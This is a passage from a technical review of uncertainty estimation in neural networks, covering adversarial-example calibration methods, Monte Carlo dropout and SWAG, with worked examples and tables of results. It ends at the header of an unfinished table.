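The same failure would defeat the purpose of adversarial examples in the ensemble recipe, because examples that no longer raise the loss don't smooth the predictions where smoothing is needed. The risk is probably lower there, since the recipe's ε is 1% of the input range, while work on robustness to attacks often uses about 3%. But training can still fail with a small ε. When Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, applied the recipe to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that read MNIST digits one pixel at a time, the networks did not converge until the researchers halved ε.

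Neither of the less compute-intensive methods was introduced with a calibration test. It is an open question whether they would help an ensemble as much as the original adversarial step does in the cases where that step helps.

### Confidence in adversarially trained networks

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups revisited the link between adversarial examples and uncertainty. They mostly used image classifiers, plus a few small recurrent networks, so their results are only weak evidence about today's much larger models.

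The broadest comparison is by Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They collected 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for accuracy under attack, and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. The ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Even on clean images, the adversarially trained networks were less confident overall, especially when they were wrong.

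A network can have low confidence in its errors and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose two networks are both right on 90% of images. The first has a confidence of 0.95 on every image, so it is badly overconfident when wrong, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.05. The second has a confidence of 0.6 when right and 0.3 when wrong. It is much less overconfident in its errors, but its ECE is 0.39 because it is far too underconfident in its correct answers. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, particularly on clean data.

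On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks were better calibrated on average, with a mean ECE of 0.19 on clean images against 0.67 for ordinary networks. These values can only be compared with each other, because 0.67 must come from a different calculation than the usual ECE formula. Under that formula, an overconfident network that gets 90% of images right cannot have an ECE above 0.1.

Some of the difference may come from the training data, because many leaderboard entries used extra data and Grabinski and colleagues trained the ordinary counterparts without any. Confidence also depended on architecture, including the activation functions and the layers that shrink the image. Two unusual designs, one of them an ensemble of three networks, had low confidence with or without adversarial training, and were no better calibrated for it.

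The confidence of adversarially trained networks helped identify their errors, but less so under unfamiliar attacks. Grabinski and colleagues tested the networks with Squares, an attack that alters the image at random, without using gradients, until the predicted label changes. On these images, confidence separated right from wrong predictions about as poorly in adversarially trained networks as in ordinary ones.

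A more controlled comparison gave a worse result for adversarial training. Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains on adversarial examples but lowers the confidence of their labels. With the same architecture and training settings, it barely changed ECE on CIFAR-10 (2.37% against 2.49% for an ordinary network) and raised it on CIFAR-100 (7.95% against 6.11%). The method was designed for robustness to attacks, so these results do not mean it failed at its purpose, but they do show that training on adversarial examples, even with softened labels, need not improve calibration on clean data.

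### Using attacks to correct confidence

For their own method, Qin and colleagues began by using attacks to measure, for every test image, the smallest change that would alter an ordinary network's prediction. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by this distance and found that confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the most easily attacked images and close to zero for the hardest to attack. ImageNet was an exception, because its most vulnerable group was fairly well calibrated. Five independently trained networks also disagreed most on the vulnerable images, which are presumably the ones where an ensemble helps most.

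This suggests correcting confidence by different amounts for different images, which temperature scaling cannot do. The starting point is label smoothing, an older technique that replaces the target of 1 for the right class with 1 − s + s/Z, and the target of 0 for each other class with s/Z, where Z is the number of classes. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Qin and colleagues' version, AR-AdaLS, gives each of ten vulnerability groups its own amount of smoothing and adjusts it after every epoch:

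new target for the right class = old target − α · (confidence − accuracy)

The confidence and accuracy are measured on the corresponding group of held-out images, and α is a step size. If a group's confidence is 0.90, its accuracy is 0.80 and α = 0.1, a target of 1 falls to 0.99. The attacks determine which images get softer labels, but the network trains only on clean images.

The table gives ECE in percent. The corrupted images have added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage.

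| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

A single AR-AdaLS network roughly matched the ensemble everywhere except on corrupted ImageNet images, where the ensemble was clearly better. Its accuracy was nearly the same as the ordinary network's, and on CIFAR-100 both reached 79.2%.

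The results on clean images come from the more computationally demanding variant, which recomputes the attacks during training. Qin and colleagues did not run it on ImageNet because of the computation required. The less demanding variant attacks a finished ordinary network once and keeps that ranking. In the running example, it would take at least 200 GPU-hours to train two networks, plus the time for the attacks, compared with 500 GPU-hours for the ensemble. Inference would take a fifth as much computation as the ensemble.

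On CIFAR-100, the lower-compute variant has little advantage over simpler corrections. Its ECE was 2.6%, against 2.8% for ordinary label smoothing. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was 14.2%, against 14.0% for temperature scaling, which takes a fraction of a second to fit. The higher-compute variant did slightly better, at 13.2%.

Averaging five separately trained AR-AdaLS networks gave an ECE of 5.1% on corrupted ImageNet, worse than the 4.2% of an ensemble of ordinary networks. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence that label smoothing has already lowered. When Qin and colleagues instead set the targets from the ensemble's averaged confidence, the ECE fell to 4.0% on corrupted ImageNet and 4.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10.

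Tomani and Buettner put calibration into the loss function itself. Their method, FALCON, makes one-step adversarial examples with ε anywhere from 0 to 0.45, far beyond the original recipe's 0.01. It sorts its predictions for a batch of these examples into ten confidence bins, computes the accuracy in each bin, and penalises the distance between each prediction's confidence and its bin's accuracy:

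L_adv = √( Σᵢ (accuracy of example i's bin − confidence on example i)² )

The original method trains the network to classify adversarial examples correctly, while FALCON only trains it to give uncertain predictions on those it misclassifies. A second penalty, applied to the clean images, spreads probability evenly across the wrong classes.

Across nine kinds of image distortion on CIFAR-10, FALCON's mean ECE was 0.127, compared with 0.178 for a deep ensemble and 0.329 for a single network trained with dropout. On news articles with randomly swapped words, the figures were 0.158, 0.218 and 0.449. The deep ensembles in both tests had five networks and used the original adversarial step, so both tests compare two uses of adversarial examples. On MNIST, the adversarially trained ensemble's mean ECE under distortion was 0.242, almost the same as the single network's 0.243, so the original adversarial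 step evidently did little for calibration under that kind of shift.

FALCON loses some accuracy, though usually not much. It scored 86.6% on CIFAR-10, against 87.2% for the single network, and 97.8% against 98.6% with LSTMs on MNIST. On ImageNet, Tomani and Buettner compared it with an ensemble of ten networks trained without adversarial examples. FALCON had the lower ECE on corrupted images (0.036 against 0.056), but the ensemble was more accurate, at 78.3% against 75.4%. An ensemble of FALCON networks closed the accuracy gap, but it requires training and running several networks.

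There are two reasons for caution about the ECE results. FALCON trains on a quantity closely modelled on ECE, so it should look best on that metric. Also, in Tomani and Buettner's test on MNIST, training with either penalty alone still improved on the ordinary network, so some of the benefit does not depend on adversarial examples.

The FALCON paper describes its method as five to ten times more carbon-efficient than an ensemble, but that figure counts the networks and leaves out FALCON's adversarial pass. With that pass included, FALCON would take about 200 GPU-hours to train in the running example, so it would reduce training compute by a factor of about two and a half compared with an ordinary five-member ensemble. It would reduce inference compute by a factor of five.

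### Raising uncertainty on unfamiliar and attacked inputs

Another goal, besides calibration under gradual distortion, is to detect inputs on which the network's predictions should not be trusted at all. In 2019 Malinin and Gales, in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, used adversarial examples as stand-ins for such inputs. A prior network is a single network that imitates an ensemble. It outputs a positive number for each class, called a concentration, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over predictive distributions. Each class's predicted probability is its concentration divided by the total. A larger total corresponds to closer agreement among the ensemble members.

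Malinin and Gales trained the network with a target concentration of 101 for the right class on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, and 1 for every other class. With ten classes, these targets give the right class a probability of 0.92 (101/110) on a clean image and 0.18 (2/11) on an adversarial one. The right class is the most probable in both cases, but the network's uncertainty is much higher on the adversarial image.

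The attacks in this test tried to change the prediction without changing the uncertainty. The joint success rate counts only attacks that change the prediction and also escape detection, and its maximum is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 attack steps, it reached 0.5 against ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, but only 0.25 against the prior network. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

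These attack tests did not include deep ensembles. Malinin and Gales compared prior networks with five-network ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but they trained those prior networks on real OOD images instead of adversarial ones. Even then, the results were mixed. Prior networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 98.2%, against 89.5% for the ensemble. Those trained on CIFAR-100 detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 57.8%, against 76.5% for the ensemble. On clean CIFAR-10 images, prior networks had an error rate of 7.5%, against 8.0% for an ordinary network, but these prior networks were also trained without adversarial images, so the comparison doesn't show how adversarial training affects their accuracy.

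Everett and colleagues attacked the uncertainty estimate directly. Their ensembles had five networks, each sampled ten times with dropout, and U(x) is the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, again the mutual information. Instead of raising the loss, their attack moves the input in the direction that makes the ensemble look most certain:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ U(x))

Training then adds a penalty, 5 · (Δ − ε/ε_max)², where Δ is the rise in uncertainty from x to x′ as a fraction of the maximum entropy. The penalty is zero when uncertainty rises in proportion to the size of the change. Everett and colleagues drew ε at random, up to 0.02, for each batch, partly because earlier work had found that networks trained at one attack strength could remain vulnerable to weaker attacks.

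They scored detection only at false-alarm rates below 1%, arguing that people stop trusting a system with a higher rate. They rescaled the score so that 0.5 represents chance performance and 1 represents perfect detection.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on labels | Adversarial training on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
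| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet subset | Adaptiope (objects) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet subset | Random noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Standard adversarial training, on labels, had no consistent effect. Adversarial training on the uncertainty usually helped a great deal, but it did worse than ordinary training for CIFAR-10 networks shown house numbers, and the ImageNet networks still detected Adaptiope images only slightly better than chance. The ordinary MNIST ensemble nearly failed on pure noise, which is easy to miss in a full AUROC because that measure gives most of its weight to higher false-alarm rates.

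Everett and colleagues also tested the label-trained ensemble with dropout switched off at prediction time, as the closest match to a deep ensemble with adversarial training. It scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in seven of its eight tests. They suspect that five weight settings are too few to represent the posterior. However, they trained every network for only ten epochs and did not include a deep ensemble without adversarial training, so the result cannot separate the effect of the adversarial step from that of having few members.

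Training on the uncertainty lowered accuracy on clean images by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet subset, and by no more than 2% elsewhere. The training target may be part of the reason, because at the largest ε the penalty pushes the networks toward the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty after a change of 2% per pixel, which a person would hardly notice. The method also makes the ensemble harder to parallelize, because U(x) depends on all five networks and they must train together. On the ImageNet subset the ensemble took 39 GPU-hours instead of 14, partly because Everett and colleagues had to split each batch across four GPUs.

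## Monte Carlo dropout

Everett and colleagues drew ten predictions from each network in their ensembles by leaving dropout switched on. On a single network, this technique is called Monte Carlo dropout and requires no adversarial examples or second training run.

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets a randomly chosen share of the hidden units, such as 20%, to zero, so that no unit can depend on another being present. At that rate, most software divides the remaining outputs by 0.8 to keep the expected total unchanged. Practitioners normally switch dropout off for predictions and use the whole network.

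Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The user runs the same input through the network T times, with a new random mask of dropped units each time, and averages the T predictions. In regression, the predictive variance is

σ\*² = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)²

where ŷₜ is the prediction from pass t and ȳ is their average. The first term, 1/τ, is the noise variance, which is the same for every input. The second is the spread between passes, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty. In classification, the user averages the probabilities and can apply the usual entropy split, with the masks as ensemble members.

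Suppose four hidden units contribute 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the output for some input, so the whole network predicts 3.0. With a dropout rate of 0.2, five passes might look like this:

| Pass | Dropped unit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.0 / 0.8 = 3.75 |
| 2 | Second | 2.1 / 0.8 = 2.63 |
| 3 | Fourth | 2.7 / 0.8 = 3.38 |
| 4 | First | 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25 |
| 5 | Third | 2.4 / 0.8 = 3.00 |

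The mean is 3.0 and the variance between passes is 0.28. If the noise variance is 0.25, the total predictive variance is 0.53. The exact variance over all 16 possible masks is 0.675, so these five passes underestimate the variance between masks by more than half.

### The Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani argued that this procedure is a form of variational inference, which picks a simple distribution q(w) and adjusts it to be as close as possible to the posterior over parameters. Their q(w) takes a learned weight matrix M for each layer and randomly sets whole columns to zero:

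W = M · diag(z), with each zⱼ equal to 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 with probability r

Here r is the dropout rate. Making q(w) close to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, means minimising

−Σₙ ∫ q(w) log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) dw + KL[ q(w) ‖ p(w) ]

The integral for each training example is an average over masks, and a single random mask gives an unbiased estimate of it. This is what an ordinary dropout training step computes. With a Gaussian prior, the KL term becomes approximately a penalty on the squared size of M, which is ordinary weight decay. The whole objective therefore matches the standard dropout loss, provided that

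τ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nλ)

where N is the number of training examples, λ the strength of the weight decay and l a constant that sets the width of the prior. A network already trained with dropout has thus, on this reading, already fitted an approximate posterior.

The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, masks that are independent across units and layers, and a rate fixed in advance. The KL divergence from a set of isolated points to a continuous prior is infinite, so the derivation approximates the KL term by replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian, as the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes. Even if all this holds, q(w) is only the best fit within its family and can still be poor.

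Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric CO₂. Far beyond the data, an ordinary network confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout left on, the prediction was still wrong, but the spread of its predictions was wide. This spread kept growing with distance from the data for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, but levelled off for networks with tanh units, whose output is bounded. In their tests, Monte Carlo dropout also had a better log-likelihood than probabilistic backpropagation and an older variational method on all ten regression datasets, though deep ensembles later beat it on most of them.

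### What it costs

In the running example, Monte Carlo dropout takes 100 GPU-hours of training, compared with 500 for a five-member ensemble, and requires storing only one network. Prediction takes T forward passes, and running them in parallel saves time but not computation. Five passes take as much compute as a five-member ensemble, and 50 take ten times as much.

The necessary number of passes varies. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for smooth plots but found ten enough for a reasonable estimate. Grefsrud and colleagues used 200 and saw no significant difference with 50 or 500. Distillation can avoid the repeated passes. *FoMo X* (2026), a paper on outlier detection models, trains one extra output to predict the logarithm of the standard deviation across dropout passes, so a single pass gives both the prediction and the estimated spread.

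Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training only if the network already has a suitable dropout rate and noise level. In the regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the noise level on held-out data. On the naval propulsion dataset, this raised the time per run from 95 to 276 seconds. They also trained for longer because dropout slows convergence.

### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

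Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, with a fixed dropout rate and regularisation, duplicating every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged.

A model with one weight makes the problem visible. Suppose it predicts y = w, the prior on w is a standard Gaussian, the noise variance is 1, and all N observations so far equal 1. The exact posterior for w has a standard deviation of 1/√(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero. With dropout, the model predicts w with probability 1 − r and 0 with probability r, so its expected squared error is

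(1 − r)(1 − w)² + r

This is lowest at w = 1 for any number of observations N. The standard deviation of the predictions is then √(r(1 − r)), or 0.30 at a dropout rate of 0.1. If 100 units contribute equally to the prediction, the standard deviation falls to 0.03. In this model, it depends on the dropout rate and the width of the layer, not on the amount of data. Larger networks can learn weights that dampen the dropout noise, but the training loss does not make them do so at the rate that Bayes' rule requires.

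The problem matters most for reinforcement learning, where an agent should explore less as it learns more. Gal and Ghahramani had reported success in a simple two-dimensional world, where an agent that chose each action with one random mask reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by sometimes acting at random needed 175. But *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports that adding dropout to a standard agent made it worse on all four Atari games tested, and sometimes worse than acting at random. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, its average never rose above −17.

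In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to the form of q(w). If the learned weights are (3, 2), dropping individual weights can produce only (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The learned weights fix these points and the dropout rate fixes their probabilities, so the data have no separate influence on the spread. At a rate of 0 the distribution collapses to a single network, and at a rate of 1 every weight is zero. Users typically choose a rate between these based on accuracy.

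Le Folgoc and colleagues demonstrated this on a regression model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout produced 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions, whose positions had nothing to do with what the data left uncertain. None of them was the true function, so dropout assigned the truth a probability of zero. This is a weaker criticism, because a deep ensemble is also a finite set of points and almost never contains the exact truth.

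### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, answered part of this criticism by learning the rate during training. This also replaces a search over rates, which is slow for large models and impossible for an agent whose data keep changing. Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate of a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so concrete dropout uses a smooth substitute:

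z̃ = sigmoid( [ log((1 − r)/r) + log(u/(1 − u)) ] / t )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant called the temperature. The smaller t is, the closer z̃ lies to 0 or 1.

The loss also needs a term that stops the dropout rate from falling to zero. *Deep Bayesian Self-Training* (2018) explains that the KL term contains the entropy of the dropout mask, which ordinary dropout can ignore because its rate is fixed. Including this entropy term favors rates near 0.5. The total loss on the data grows with the number of training examples, but the entropy term does not, so more data lowers the rate.

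In the one-weight model, ignoring weight decay, the learned dropout rate r minimises Nr/2 − H(r), where H(r) is the entropy of the mask. This gives r = 1/(1 + e^(N/2)). The table gives the resulting standard deviations.

| Observations | Dropout at a rate of 0.1 | Dropout with a learned rate | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

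The fixed rate happens to be right for ten observations. The learned rate makes the spread shrink, but far too fast. This agrees with Osband and colleagues, who concluded that concrete dropout improves the approximation without a guarantee on its error or on how quickly it converges. Learning the rate does seem stable in practice. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) found that the learned rates in a convolutional network for geophysical data ended at the same values wherever they started between 0 and 0.5.

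### Why the masks stay near one mode

Gal and Ghahramani's q(w) is highly multimodal, as they say, in the sense that it consists of many separate points, but these points are not separate modes of the loss. All masks use the same learned weights, and at a dropout rate of 0.1 any two masks have about 81% of the units in common. Training adjusts the shared weights so that nearly every mask predicts the same examples well, which favours masks that compute similar functions. Independently trained networks are not constrained in this way. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) likewise concludes that weight sharing probably confines dropout to one mode, and Gillis and Trappenberg add that the method therefore tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data.

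Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on small regression problems. They trained networks on 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions with an exact posterior, and a Bayesian neural network fitted by careful sampling. Uncertainty from both of these models was much higher inside the gap and beyond the data, while the spread from dropout stayed nearly constant everywhere. Combining networks trained from different random starts restored the expected rise in uncertainty, particularly when they were trained without dropout, but this is an ensemble and requires training several networks.

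These networks were small and used a single dropout rate of 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before rejecting the method. Foong and colleagues (2019) prove that, on some simple datasets, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and Monte Carlo dropout cannot both fit the data confidently and become less certain between well-separated clusters. The growing spread in the CO₂ test does not contradict this, because it occurred beyond the data rather than between clusters. The spread may have grown partly because ReLU outputs grow with distance, which also magnifies the dropout noise.

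### Dropout in the last layer only

If only the last layer uses dropout, the network can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last layer for each sample. Suppose the last layer takes 1% of the computation. Fifty samples then take 0.99 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.49 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction, instead of 50 times.

Last-layer dropout saves computation by treating the earlier layers as certain. If those layers map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, the two images get the same prediction under any last-layer dropout mask. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a comparison in which last-layer dropout clearly improved on a single network's probabilities but gave only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of a deep ensemble.

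Gal and Ghahramani's digit classifier had dropout only before its last layer, so it did not meet the condition for their full derivation. Its uncertainty estimates were still useful as warnings. When they gradually rotated an image of a 1, the network began to classify it as a 5, but the outputs of the 100 passes then varied widely, even though some gave the 5 a probability close to 1.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

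Monte Carlo dropout remains common because it takes only a few lines of code. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses it in a recurrent network that stands in for engineering simulations. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as a widely used baseline and a lightweight option when resources are limited, but rate it below deep ensembles under distribution shift. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) found that ensembles of last layers on a shared network ran faster than both Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on small embedded processors.

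Monte Carlo dropout is harder to justify for many large language models because they are trained without dropout. They train on most of their data only about once, so they need less protection against overfitting. Users can still turn dropout on after training, but the variational argument no longer applies because the weights were never fitted to work with random masks. The spread of the predictions then measures how sensitive the answer is to dropping random units, which may or may not track the chance that the answer is wrong.

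The dropout rate can then be set freely. *UAT-LITE* (2026), a method for pretrained transformers, uses 0.1 for the embeddings, 0.2 for the attention layers and 0.3 for the feed-forward layers to balance variability and stability. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) points out that most earlier work did not separately test where in the network dropout is applied.

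Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent test on language models in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They had five open models solve mathematical word problems with dropout off, then kept the written reasoning fixed and reran each model with dropout on. They measured the mutual information between the answer and the dropout mask, and converted it to a confidence with a fixed decreasing function. The estimate settled after about five passes.

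The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on GSMHard, the hardest of the three datasets. The alternatives that don't use labels either use the model's token probabilities or ask the model whether its answer is true. Isotonic regression, applied here to the probabilities of the answer's tokens, uses labelled examples to fit a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Best alternative without labels | Monte Carlo dropout | Isotonic regression |
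|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 0.320 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 0.251 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 32% | 0.556 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 0.256 | 0.188 | 0.077 |

Dropout beat every uncorrected alternative on GSMHard, but on the two easier datasets it did so in only one of ten cases. Ma and colleagues also chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset. A higher rate lowers confidence overall, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. Isotonic regression was better than dropout for four of the five models and needs no extra passes. In their tests, 50 labelled examples were often enough to fit it. Because the reasoning stays fixed, this use of dropout also misses uncertainty about whether the model would have reasoned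 differently.

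## SWAG, a Gaussian fitted to the weights visited in training

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights visited late in training, when they keep moving around a region of low loss. It estimates the spread of the predictions from the training run, whereas with Monte Carlo dropout the spread depends heavily on a dropout rate that the user usually picks. SWAG needs only one training run and no adversarial examples.

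### Gradient descent as approximate sampling

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using the gradient on a small random batch, which is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data. Most training schedules gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets the step size, so that the noise has less effect and the weights settle. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights approach a minimum and then keep moving around it, because the noise pushes them away and the gradient pulls them back. The pull is weaker where the loss is flatter, so the weights move further in flat directions. The posterior over the weights is also wider in those directions, because many values there fit the data about equally well.

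Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the two distributions match. For a model with one weight, their results reduce to

variance of the weight under SGD = εc / (2aS)

variance of the weight under the posterior = 1 / (Na)

Here ε is the learning rate, S the batch size, N the number of training examples, a the curvature of the average loss at the minimum, and c the variance of the gradient across examples. The two variances are equal when ε = 2S/(Nc). With a = 2, c = 1, S = 10 and N = 1,000, this learning rate is 0.02 and both variances are 0.0005. A learning rate of 0.1 would make the SGD variance five times too large.

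With many weights, one learning rate can correct only the overall scale of the distribution. The shape is right only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. If one direction had ten times the curvature of another and ten times the noise variance, the extra noise would cancel the effect of the extra curvature. The weights would then vary equally in both directions during SGD, although the posterior variance is ten times smaller in the steeper one.

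The SGD variance also does not depend on N. Ten times as much data cuts the posterior variance to a tenth, but the SGD variance shrinks only if we lower the learning rate or raise the batch size. Dropout with a fixed rate has a similar flaw.

The derivation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian and the same throughout the region that the weights visit, that the steps are small, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Mandt and colleagues found a good match on linear and logistic regression, where these assumptions are plausible.

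Deep networks violate some of the theory's assumptions. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, which introduced SWAG, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) measured the curvature of the loss for a trained 164-layer network. It ranged from −272 to 3,580, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. The learning rates derived from the theory were also about ten times larger than practical ones. However, the total amount of gradient noise was nearly constant late in training, as the theory requires.

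The theory therefore motivates SWAG but does not guarantee a good fit. Maddox and colleagues also checked the fit directly by measuring the loss along the Gaussian's main directions. The loss rose more slowly in the directions where the Gaussian was wider, as it should. But a training run explores only a few of the millions of directions, and they expect SWAG to understate the variance in most of the others.

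### The SWAG procedure

SWAG extends stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an earlier method that averages the weights visited at a constant learning rate and uses the average as a single network. SWAG also records how the weights vary around that average:

1. Train the network as usual until it performs well, or start from a pretrained one.
2. Continue with SGD at a fairly high constant learning rate.
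3. At regular intervals, usually once per epoch, update a running average of the weights and another of their squares.
4. Each time, store the difference between the current weights and their running average. Keep only the last K of these deviations, as the columns of a matrix D.
5. After training, draw several weight settings from the resulting Gaussian and average their predictions.

The formula for drawing one weight setting is

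w̃ = w̄ + (1/√2) · s · z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) · D z₂

where w̄ is the average of the weights, s holds the standard deviation of each weight, and z₁ and z₂ are lists of independent standard Gaussian random numbers. The list z₁ has one number per weight, and z₂ has one per stored deviation. The s term changes every weight independently. The D term moves the weights along the stored deviations, so weights that changed together in training also change together in the samples. Each term on its own would supply roughly the full variance of the weights, so the formula halves both.

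Suppose a network has two weights and SWAG collects them over three epochs:

| Time | Weights | Running average | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.0, 3.0) | (1.0, 3.0) | – |
| Epoch 1 | (1.4, 2.6) | (1.2, 2.8) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Epoch 2 | (0.6, 3.4) | (1.0, 3.0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Epoch 3 | (1.4, 2.2) | (1.1, 2.8) | (0.3, −0.6) |

The average of the squared weights is (1.32, 8.04). Subtracting the squares of the final averages, 1.21 and 7.84, gives variances of 0.11 and 0.20, so s = (0.33, 0.45). If the random draws are z₁ = (1, 1) and z₂ = (1, −1, 0), the s term adds (0.23, 0.32). D z₂ is the first deviation minus the second, (0.6, −0.6), which the formula halves to (0.3, −0.3) because K = 3. Adding both terms to the final averages, (1.1, 2.8), gives sampled weights of (1.63, 2.82).

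The Gaussian keeps only part of the correlation between the weights. In this example, the correlation is −0.94 across the four visited points but −0.54 in the Gaussian, because the s term adds independent noise.

The scale of the Gaussian is partly a choice. Maddox and colleagues tried several scales and found that one half worked best. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which uses SWAG in a model of the forces between atoms, gives a formula that halves only the variance from the s term. In the two-weight example, this would make both variances almost 60% larger. The learning rate also affects the scale, and Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate on held-out data. They say SWAG has an advantage over temperature scaling because it needs no held-out data, but it loses this advantage if the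 user has to tune the learning rate that way.

### Compute and storage

SWAG adds little to the 100 GPU-hours of training in the running example. On CIFAR, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and began collecting weights after epoch 160, so they needed no extra epochs. On ImageNet, they trained finished networks for ten more epochs, about a tenth of a typical 90-epoch run.

Storage is a bigger burden. SWAG keeps K deviations and two running averages, each as large as the network. At the paper's setting of K = 20, that makes 22 copies of the weights, compared with five for a five-member ensemble. The copies can stay outside GPU memory, but for a language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, they would take up 308 GB. (Storing the full covariance matrix would be hopeless, since even a network with 10 million weights has 10^14 pairs of them.)

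Predictions also take more computation. Maddox and colleagues averaged 30 samples, which requires 30 forward passes, six times as many as a five-member ensemble. In one of their CIFAR-100 tests, about three samples were enough to match the NLL of the plain SWA network, but the results stabilized only with about 30.

Many image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages measured on the training data. These averages are wrong for newly sampled weights, and Maddox and colleagues found that recomputing them for every sample improved the NLL considerably. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a training pass, so recomputing the averages over the whole training set for 30 samples takes about as much computation as ten epochs of training. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random tenth of the training data instead.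 Drawing the samples once and keeping them avoids repeating this work for every prediction.

### Calibration results

The table compares SWAG with alternatives built on the same kind of network. The CIFAR-100 and STL-10 columns are for a wide residual network, and the ImageNet columns are for a 152-layer residual network. STL-10 has mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10, but its photographs come from a different source, so testing CIFAR-10 networks on it measures calibration under distribution shift. ECE is in percent and is computed with 20 bins.

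| Method | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet NLL | STL-10 ECE | STL-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
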